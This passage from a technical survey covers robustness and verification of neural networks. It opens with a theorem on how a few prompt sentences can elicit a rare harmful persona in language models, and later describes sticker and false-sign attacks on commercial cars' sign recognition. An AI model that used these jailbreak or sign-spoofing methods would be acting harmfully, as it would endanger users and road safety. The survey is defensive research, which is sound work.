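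(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

The rarity of the behaviour gives little protection, because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. From experiments with the Llama family of models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If ln(1/α) is 30, the bad writer starts with a weight of about one in ten trillion. Even then, with β = 5 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 7.2, so eight sentences are enough. If the developer generates 1,000 answers each time and releases only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about one and a half more sentences.

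Wolf and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to display an unwanted trait, then fed samples of its writing to the ordinary chat model. The chat model's behaviour changed at close to the length the theory predicted, about three sentences. However, the experiment used a small model that is now old, and the separately trained version was only a stand-in for the bad writer in the theory. Wolf and colleagues also found signs that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, which would make it easier to trigger, though they leave this as a conjecture.

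The theorem assumes that the bad writer stays bad whatever the prompt. This is a strong assumption about something nobody can locate inside a model, and the theorem would not apply if training removed the behaviour completely. It also applies only to the model itself, without any filter around it. Still, of all the results on language models, this one seems closest to what attackers do, since many jailbreaks work by getting the model to play a character who would comply.

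### Accuracy against robustness in classifiers

Theorists have asked whether making image classifiers resistant to small changes in the input must reduce their accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple case in which it must. Each input belongs to one of two classes and has one strong feature that indicates the right class, say, 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, each only slightly more likely to indicate the right class than the wrong one. The average of the weak features is right more than 99% of the time, so an accurate classifier will rely on them.

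The attacker can shift every feature by a small amount, which is too little to reverse the strong feature but enough to make the weak ones look typical of the other class. A classifier that was 99% accurate then gets at most 19% of inputs right. To reach 99% without an attack, the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the 5% of cases where the strong feature is wrong. Under attack, the other 95% of inputs look just like those cases, because the strong feature indicates one class and the weak ones indicate the other. On these inputs, the classifier follows the strong feature, which is now right, at most a fifth of the time, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

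A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. So in this example the developer must choose between 99% accuracy without an attacker and 95% with one, and more training data won't help. The example shows that such a trade-off can exist, though not that real images have one.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict in several standard image collections. They found that images of different classes were more than twice as far apart as the changes researchers usually allow attackers to make. In principle, a classifier could therefore label every image correctly and keep the same answer throughout the attacker's range. They blame current training methods for the accuracy that developers lose in practice when they make classifiers robust. Their argument shows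 that a good classifier exists but not how to train one, and it covers only small changes to pixels, so it gives no assurance about a large sticker on a road sign.

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) study how large a model must be to be robust. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant *L*, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. When *L* is low, small changes to the input have only small effects on the output. For a model with *p* parameters that closely fits *n* training examples, each made up of *d* numbers, they prove that *L* must be at least about √(*nd*/*p*).

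The proof assumes that the training labels contain some random noise, that the model fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, and that the inputs spread widely over all *d* dimensions. When inputs are spread this way, a smooth function gives nearly the same value for almost all of them, so its chance of matching *n* noisy labels is only about e^(−*nd*/*L*²). A model with *p* parameters can represent about e^*p* distinct functions. For one of them to match, *p* must be at least about *nd*/*L*², which rearranges to the law.

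The MNIST collection of handwritten digits has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. Roughly 60,000 parameters could be enough to fit the labels, but a smooth fit would take about 60,000 × 784, or 47 million. Both figures leave out constant factors. Bubeck and Sellke expect the true requirement to be lower, because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Without the premise about how inputs spread, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) proves only that *L* is at least about √(*n*/*p*), which no longer rules out a smooth fit with about *n* parameters.

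The law could be a problem for designers who must fit a model onto a small chip in a car. It sets only a minimum size, so a larger model may still be easy to fool. It probably has little bearing on large language models, because developers usually train them on most of the text only a few times, and the models don't fit the text as closely as the law assumes.

### Cases outside the proofs

Restricting a model to a narrow set of inputs removes many of the difficulties. If a model reads four sensors and each can show 100 different values, there are 100 million possible inputs, and a computer that tests 1,000 a second can try them all in about 28 hours. For a function such as opening a valve above a certain pressure, a formula can supply the right answer for each input. Testing every input is infeasible for the handwritten digits, since a greyscale image of 784 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible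 forms. For language models, Wolf and colleagues note that limiting prompt length may act as a guardrail, although they estimate that even a few sentences can be too long.

Letting a classifier abstain also changes the results. In the example from Tsipras and colleagues, suppose the classifier answers only when the strong feature and the average of the weak ones agree. Without an attack, it answers about 95% of the time and is almost never wrong. An attacker who shifts the weak features makes the two disagree whenever the strong feature is right, so the classifier abstains on 95% of inputs and answers wrongly only on the 5% where the strong feature was already misleading. The attacker can still stop the classifier from answering most inputs, which may be tolerable in a car that can slow down and pull over but is much worse in an aircraft that needs the answer to land.

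Barriers outside the model can work where the harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build in such cases, and their theorem concerns outputs whose harm is hard to judge. A rule that an infusion pump must never exceed a set hourly dose is decidable, and a few lines of conventional code can enforce it exactly, whatever prompt reached the model. But an attacker who controls the model can still make it choose any dose below the maximum, including one that is wrong for the patient.

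## Training perception models to resist altered inputs

In theory, an image classifier can be both accurate and hard to fool with small changes, but the theory doesn't include a method for training one. The most studied method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and corrects the resulting mistakes. Under a strong attack, an ordinary classifier gets almost every image wrong, while the best adversarially trained one gets about three in four right on a standard test with tiny images. Tests on real cars measure something quite different, and their results are mixed.

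### Attacking the model during training

The loss is the measure of error that training reduces. It is near zero when the model confidently gives the right label and grows as the answer gets worse. In adversarial training, the developer tries to reduce the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this goal as a minimum over a maximum:

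min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, and L is the loss. The attacker picks the change δ from a set S of permitted changes to maximize the loss, and the developer picks θ to minimize that maximum loss.

Researchers have to decide what S contains. Much of their work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, each 32 pixels square. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, and the usual limit lets the attacker change each value by up to 8, written as 8/255. A red value of 120 can therefore become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in the picture at once, but the result usually looks unchanged or slightly grainy to a person.

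With 17 possible values for each number, one picture has up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ permitted versions, so nobody can try them all. The training program looks for a bad one by a method called projected gradient descent:

1. It starts from a small random change within the limit.
2. It calculates the gradient, which shows for each of the 3,072 numbers whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
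3. It moves every number by 2 in the harmful direction.
4. If any number is now more than 8 away from its original value, it moves that number back to the limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues repeat the last three steps ten times. Ten changes of 2 add up to 20, which is enough for any number to reach the edge of its range.

The program then feeds the altered images to the model with their correct labels, calculates how each of the model's parameters (its weights) affects the loss, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. For the next batch of images, it computes new alterations against the updated model. Many developers also include the loss on unaltered images, so that the model doesn't lose too much accuracy on them. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step search makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as usual.

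The search may miss the worst change to an input, so a model that passes could still fail under a better search, and only a proof could rule that out.

### Defences that only hid their weaknesses

Many early defences seemed strong because the attacks used to test them were weak. Suppose a defender rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 32 before the model sees it. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and an attack that relies on it can't find which way to change the input. Researchers call this gradient masking. The model still has its old weaknesses, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation and calculating useful gradients from that. The remedy is to test each defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence.

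*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews the history of failed defences against altered inputs. Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from one 2018 conference. In 2020 Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than reported for all but one, often by more than ten percentage points. A more recent type of defence passes each image through a diffusion model, an image generator, to remove any tampering. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues showed that this protection collapses once the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and accounts for the randomness in the cleaning. Taking a majority vote over several cleaned copies did not prevent this.

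AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, is now the standard test. It runs four attacks and has no settings for the tester to get wrong. Two of the attacks follow gradients of different loss functions, and the third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth tries random square patches and keeps those that push the model towards a wrong answer. It needs no gradients, so it can work where a defence masks them. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their AutoAttack results.

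Testing with AutoAttack can still overestimate a model's robustness. Talluri mentions a later attack that did more damage than AutoAttack to 16 of 20 defended models. Robustness to one kind of change is also weak evidence of robustness to others. In a study of 16 models and nine kinds of attack, accuracy fell below random guessing when the attacker could always choose the most damaging attack.

### The best results so far

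Papers on robust models usually don't report how accurate an ordinary model would be on the same task. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) added that comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench, which has four rankings. This table shows the most robust model in each ranking, with its accuracy on unaltered images ("clean") and under AutoAttack ("robust"). ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

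| Images | Limit on the change | Clean | Robust | Best ordinary model, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 over the whole image | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

In the second row, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1.

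The robust models trail the best ordinary ones in clean accuracy by 4 to 21 points. Part of that gap is unrelated to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap fell to between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the ranking. These figures are approximate because he had to use a similar architecture, not the same one, for about half the models. In the second row, the most robust model is 0.17 points more accurate than the ordinary model it was compared with. Robustness therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on the easiest test but by a large amount on CIFAR-100.

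All four leading models come from a 2024 paper by Amini and colleagues, who took robust models that were already trained and suppressed small variations in their internal signals. Bunzel found no RobustBench entry newer than 2024, and no later model seems to have beaten 75.28% on the main CIFAR-10 test, although other parts of AI have advanced a great deal in those two years. Researchers may have partly lost interest in this benchmark, but it is also hard to improve on.

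An attacker who knows the model and can edit its input would still succeed on about one in four CIFAR-10 images. This is a rate per image rather than a failure rate per hour, so it can't be compared directly with an integrity level.

### A ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether bigger models and more data could solve the problem. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used image generators to make up to 100 million more, and trained models of 6 million to 316 million parameters on them. They then fitted a formula to the results:

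loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but E stays constant, which limits robust accuracy to about 90% even if generated images are as good as real ones. Their best model reached 73.71%, three percentage points above the previous record. Reaching human performance by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

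To find out why there was a ceiling, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong, and they sometimes got them wrong too. Using their answers and those of GPT-4, a language model that can process images, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly matched their labels. In 39% of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, such as a horse that now looked like another animal. If people got all the other test images right, their average score would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling in the formula.

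The study was very small, with only three participants, all from the research team, and the close match may be partly luck. Still, the study suggests that 8/255 is too generous a limit for such small pictures, and that a perfect score would be meaningless. But bad test images don't explain most of the model's failures. Removing the 727 bad images raises its score only to 79.49%, and it still gets 1,902 images wrong that people could reasonably be expected to recognise.

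### More data and more computation

Recent ordinary models have learned from far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, which might have made them robust without special training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 of these models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. It used visible attacks that require no knowledge of the model, such as overlaying a geometric pattern on the photograph, pasting in other objects or changing the style, so the results can't be compared with AutoAttack scores.

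Ten times as much training data reduced the attack success rate by about 3.2 points on average. By the study's formula, going from the smallest collection to the largest reduces the rate from about 36% to 23%. Ten times as many parameters reduced it by 13.4 points, but the larger models had usually also been trained on more data, and these two figures don't separate the effects of model size and data. Data selection also mattered. The best model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than the rates of models trained on about 155 times as many images with less selection.

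Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a model on images covered with geometric patterns. It then handled new shapes, but not new colours. Six people who tried the patterned images got more than 93% right at every difficulty level, so the pictures were still recognisable to people. A car's model retrained on photographs of altered signs may likewise fail on a sticker in a new colour.

Another idea is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues found in 2025 that this helped language models resist many text jailbreaks. It helped much less against attacks that used images. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the success rate of attacks on o1-v, an early reasoning model that accepts images, fell from 46% to 39% with the most computation shown. The attackers had designed the images to fool a different model, so images designed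 for o1-v would probably have succeeded more often. Newer models may be harder to fool.

McDonald and colleagues think reasoning can only help if the model perceives the image roughly as it is. They compared three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. Under attack, the ordinary version averaged 1.0 across four benchmarks, a version with some adversarial training averaged 20.1, and one with extensive adversarial training averaged 61.5. They then told each model to ignore any text in the image, while an attacker altered the image to make the model repeat an insult written there. The instruction made the attack much harder on the extensively trained version, but the attack still succeeded on the ordinary one.

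Another attack was designed to make the models label a football as a cube. Noise that hardly changed the ball was enough to fool the ordinary model, but fooling the most robust one required making the ball look like a cube. Some of the invalid CIFAR-10 images arose in the same way. This is a good sign because a person might notice such a change. For safety-critical uses, extra computation therefore looks like a supplement to adversarial training, and it takes time that may not be available when a car is approaching a junction.

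### Doctored signs and commercial cars

The 8/255 test assumes that the attacker can edit an image after the camera has taken it, which a vandal with a sticker can't do. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of stickers along the edges of traffic signs, explains that physical attacks usually need much larger changes, because the effect has to survive the camera and the conditions on the road. But a sticker can also change colours by more than the eight steps the test allows, so we can't infer from a model's score at 8/255 how accurate it will be when a sign has a sticker on it.

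*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. For years afterwards, researchers mostly tested their attacks on research models or on a single type of car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent cars from leading brands. All three attacks use printed stickers to stop a car from recognising a real sign.

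Wang and colleagues didn't have access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to work on two publicly available models and hoped they would also work on the cars. They put stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs on the roof of a car park and drove past at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, three times for each combination of sticker, sign and car. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

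Each of the 30 combinations was run only three times. Of these combinations, 28 failed every time, and the other two, both on the stop sign and the same car, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks designed against one research model were used on another.

One possible reason for the low rate is that cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A sticker meant to hide a sign from such a car must work along the whole approach, because one clear view is enough for the car to store the sign. For the same reason, an attacker using a false sign needs the car to detect it only once.

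Suppose a car needs one second to memorise a sign, first sees it from 50 metres away, and has an 80% chance of being fooled in each second. At 30 mph it has about four seconds, so the chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The chance of making it see a false sign at least once is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%. At the 5 mph of the test, the car has about 22 seconds, and the chance of hiding the sign drops below 1%. The slow speed probably made the cars look more secure than they would be on the road, although this calculation wrongly assumes that the outcome in each second is independent of the others.

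Wang and colleagues applied a similar calculation to measurements on research models at normal road speeds. One well-known sticker attack hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but they estimate that it would fool a car that remembers signs it has detected on only 6.6% of approaches. The share of frames in which a sign is hidden can therefore greatly overstate how often the attack would fool a car.

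Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the only car without it resisted every sticker and the car that missed the stop sign had it. Many of the attacks may have failed because a sticker designed against one model often doesn't work on another, but nobody outside the companies can check this while the software is secret. The tests also don't show how the cars would fare against an attacker who obtained the software and designed stickers directly against it.

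False signs have worked far better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested pictures that a car mistakes for a sign but most people don't. They drove two commercial cars past the pictures ten times in each set-up, with the picture in front of the car or off to the side. In 97% of the runs, the car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing. When they showed such pictures to 121 people, 21% thought they saw a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so some drivers might find them odd.

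This result fits the calculation by Wang and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the later study. The result comes from tests of two unnamed brands on one sunny afternoon, and a stronger attack may explain part of the difference. In both studies, an attack on the commercial cars counted as successful if it changed the display, which a driver can ignore. Ma and colleagues tested an automated car in a simulator, where a false stop sign made it stop in all ten runs. Earlier attacks never made it stop, because it recognised their false signs only at close range, too late to react.

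Attackers can also target the sensors. *PaniCar* (2025), a study of emergency-vehicle lights and driver-assistance cameras, cites research on infrared laser reflections on signs, images projected for a split second, and attacks on car radar. Adversarial training against small pixel changes isn't designed for any of these. A second source of information, such as a map, might expose a false sign. Wang and colleagues confirmed that 13 leading US brands use cameras to recognize signs, but for 12 of them, they found no evidence in the websites and manuals that the car checks the camera against anything else.

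## Proving that a network resists attack

Testing a model shows only that the attempted attacks failed. A proof can cover every change to an input within a stated limit, including changes nobody has thought of. Researchers can now produce such proofs for small networks with a few inputs, such as those that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. They can also produce them for many photographs, if the attacker may change each one only very slightly. Large language models are still far too big and complicated for these methods.

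### Reluplex and collision avoidance

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of permitted inputs and a desired property of the output, and tries to prove that the property holds for all those inputs. Networks consist mostly of weighted sums, which are easy to reason about, but the functions between the sums make the proof difficult. A common one, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we knew which ReLUs had negative inputs, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and a computer could check the property quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of ReLUs with negative inputs and ReLUs without.

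Guy Katz and colleagues published a method called Reluplex in 2017 that avoids trying most of these combinations. It searches for a counterexample, an input that breaks the property:

1. It assumes the opposite of the property and treats the input and output of each ReLU as two unrelated unknowns.
2. It uses the simplex method, a standard technique for linear equations and inequalities, to find values that satisfy all the linear conditions.
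3. It checks whether each pair of values really fits the ReLU function, and adjusts the pairs that don't.
4. If one ReLU keeps causing trouble, it splits the problem into two cases, one with a negative input to that ReLU and one with a positive input, and works on each separately.

If the search finds values that satisfy every constraint, the developer has a real input on which the network fails. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists, which proves the property.

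Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. This version has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible instructions. The system chooses the instruction with the lowest score. One property they checked is that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Engineers can write such a property because the inputs have physical meanings, unlike the pixels of a camera image. The property also covers a whole region of flight situations, not just those close to one example.

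The researchers wrote ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows step by step how engineers can now run one of these tools from commercial software.

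Levy and Perl point out that exact verification is NP-complete, which means that every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. They conclude that it is impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. That is true of Reluplex, but newer tools have handled much larger networks on some problems, largely because they calculate bounds before splitting the problem into cases.

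### Calculating bounds on the output

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, x₁ between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.6. It calculates

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂

and we want to prove that y is always above 0.7.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates a lower and an upper bound on each value in the network. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.3 and 1.7, and the difference x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. For the lower bound on y, the method subtracts the highest h₂ from the lowest h₁, which gives 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. The upper bound is 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Since the lower bound of 0.6 is below 0.7, the proof fails.

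The property still holds. The lowest h₁ requires x₁ to be 0.9, while the highest h₂ requires it to be 1.1, and x₁ can't be both. Interval bounds lose this connection because they keep only a lower and an upper bound at each step.

A better method keeps the formulas. Because both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged,

y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

The first input cancels out, so y lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and the property holds. Real verifiers do the same with thousands of variables, working backwards from the output to the inputs, a method called linear bound propagation. It is slower than the interval method but still runs quickly on graphics processors.

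### Splitting the uncertain cases

The cancellation worked because we knew what each ReLU would do. If x₁ can instead be anything from 0.4 to 1.2, the difference z = x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.8, so the second ReLU may or may not set it to zero.

The verifier can handle this by replacing the bent ReLU function with a straight line that never lies below it. The line from 0 at z = −0.2 to 0.8 at z = 0.8 gives

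h₂ ≤ 0.8z + 0.16

and therefore

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.8(x₁ − x₂) − 0.16 = 0.2x₁ + 1.8x₂ − 0.16.

The lowest value of this expression is 0.64, when both inputs are 0.4. The proof fails again, this time because the straight line is only an approximation.

Splitting the problem at z = 0 solves this. If z is positive, h₂ equals z and y is 2x₂, which is at least 0.8. If z is negative, h₂ is zero and y is x₁ + x₂, which is also at least 0.8. The property therefore holds in both cases. This procedure is called branch-and-bound. The verifier calculates bounds for a case, drops the case if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise splits it again. In the worst case, the number of cases doubles at every split, but good bounds let the verifier drop most of them early.

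The leading tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, works this way. Some proofs need a line below the ReLU instead of above it, and this line can have different slopes. The tool adjusts these slopes, the "alpha" in its name, in small steps to make the bounds as tight as it can. The "beta" part uses what each split has established, such as "z is positive", to calculate the bounds. For small networks, the tool can also use a general-purpose optimisation program.

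Much current research concerns which ReLU to split first. Davis et al. (2026) sped up both alpha-beta-CROWN and Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, by trying out possible splits before choosing one. The difficulty of verification also depends on how a network is built. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen wrote a program that rearranges a network to make it harder to verify while keeping its outputs exactly the same.

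### What the verifiers can handle

The verification competition VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, held in Lisbon in July 2026. It had 13 tools and 3,618 problems, and alpha-beta-CROWN won, as it had the year before. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one, because a false proof is much worse than no proof.

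This table shows alpha-beta-CROWN's 2025 results on four sets of problems that the organisers reused in 2026 with the same time limits.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 100 | 29 | 71 |
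| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 137 | 38 | 25 |

The photograph results slightly understate what the tool can do, because its developers proposed both sets and left out images that a simpler method could verify. But the tool reached no answer on more than a third of the CIFAR-100 problems.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million, but only 18 problems used it, and some of these let the attacker change just a single pixel. The time limit for all 18 was six hours, an average of 20 minutes each. Small controllers are much more promising for safety-critical use. One set of problems uses controllers that take two to six numbers as input, and the proof has to cover every state the system can be in, not just those near particular examples. In 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN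 solved all 12 of these problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

Researchers usually report an image classifier's certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no permitted change can alter the label. Networks trained in the ordinary way are very hard to verify. In certified training, the developer calculates an upper bound on the loss that any permitted change could cause and trains the network to reduce that bound. Adversarial training reduces only the loss on the worst changes that an attack finds.

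Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that their co-author Konstantin Kaulen trained with the latest certified methods. On CIFAR-10, with changes to each colour value limited to 2/255, the best network had a certified accuracy of 66.04% and an ordinary accuracy, on unaltered images, of 83.54%. At the usual limit of 8/255, these fell to 35.49% and 57.19%. The most robust adversarially trained model labels 75.28% of images correctly in attack tests at that limit, more than twice the certified figure, but nobody has proved that a better attack wouldn't lower its score. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best certified accuracy was 28.35%, with a limit of only 1/255.

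A car maker could hardly use a classifier that misclassifies more than 40% of unaltered images. Requiring tight bounds restricts what a network can learn, which probably explains much of the lost accuracy.

Verification is also slow. Kaulen gave alpha-beta-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and 2,994 timed out. Those alone would take about 35 days if run one after another. On one wide network, the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images, so the network's true robust accuracy could be as low as the certified 60.28% or as high as 74.61%.

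In 2025, the National Academies said these methods apply only to highly restrictive classes of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks. Little in the 2026 figures contradicts this.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the size problem by treating the network as a black box. Talluri credits the method to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The developer makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on them and takes the most common answer. The guarantee applies to this vote, not to the network's answer on the original image.

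The noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with standard deviation σ, independently for each colour value. Suppose the network gives the top answer on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius R is about 1.16. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

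The formula comes from the case where a flat boundary separates the images the network labels "stop sign" from all others, and our image lies on the "stop sign" side at distance d from the boundary. A noisy copy gets the wrong label only if the noise pushes it more than d towards the boundary, so the share p of copies labelled correctly is Φ(d/σ), which gives d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). If an attacker moves the image by less than d, it stays on the same side, and the network still labels more than half of its noisy copies "stop sign". Real boundaries are irregular, but Cohen and colleagues proved that for a given p, no shape is worse for the defender than a flat one.

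Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so the developer has to estimate p from a sample. At 99.9% confidence, the procedure sets p too high in at most one case in 1,000. That is the chance of a wrong estimate, not the share of attacks that get through. Every change within the stated radius fails unless the estimate is too high, in which case the radius may be too large.

If all *n* noisy copies get the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/*n*). Establishing that p is at least 0.99 takes 688 copies. Reducing the chance of error to one in a billion raises that number only to about 2,060. Raising the radius R from 1.16 to 2 with the same noise requires a p of about 0.99997, which takes some 218,000 copies that all agree to establish with 99.9% confidence.

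A car's camera sends about 30 frames a second, so certifying each frame with 688 copies would require running the network more than 20,000 times a second. At 99.9% confidence, up to 108 of the 108,000 frames in an hour could get too large a radius. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the image harder to recognise. With σ = 0.5, the typical noise is half the full range from black to white, so the network must be good at recognising very grainy images.

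Smoothing works on full-sized photographs, which exact verifiers can handle only for very limited changes. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% for changes of up to 0.5. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. Later methods may do better.

These percentages apply only to tiny changes, though they look high beside those from exact verification. A standard ImageNet picture, 224 pixels square, has 150,528 colour values. A Euclidean distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all of them changes each by about a third of one step on the scale from 0 to 255. The 4/255 limit in tests of adversarially trained ImageNet models allows a distance of about 6.1, roughly 12 times as far. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the radius of 1.16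 in the example.

### Language and aircraft cameras

Words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, since replacing "increase" with "decrease" changes one word and reverses the instruction. The sentence problems in VNN-COMP therefore use an existing language model to turn each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network uses to sort the sentences into two classes. In one version, the network recognises people asking whether they are talking to a robot, and in the other it deals with medical questions that a chatbot might answer harmfully. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, with typing errors, changed words and paraphrases, and drew the smallest box in the 30-dimensional space that contained all the versions. The verifier has to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label.

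In 2025 alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 433 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 647. Some of the counterexamples may be harmless, because a box also contains points that no sentence produces. An attacker may also find a wording that falls outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proofs cover only the small classifier of about 4,000 parameters, not the language model that produces the numbers. The designers suggest using such classifiers to screen what goes into larger systems, which seems reasonable.

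Language models are transformers, a type of network that is particularly hard to verify. The competition includes two transformers, with 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, that classify small images. The alpha-beta-CROWN team reduced the number of layers in both to make verification manageable, and the two networks classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Researchers have made more progress with aircraft vision by reducing the number of inputs a verifier must handle. In one set of problems, a network uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. An image generator attached to the front of the network draws the camera's view from four numbers, which give the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two features of the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs to check instead of thousands. In 2025 six tools solved all 60 problems, proving in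 59 of them that the steering output stayed within set bounds. The proofs cover every image the generator can draw, but those may not include a taxiway with a false line painted on it.

Results were less encouraging for a larger network from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. The two tools tried on it found counterexamples to all six properties.

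### What a proof leaves out

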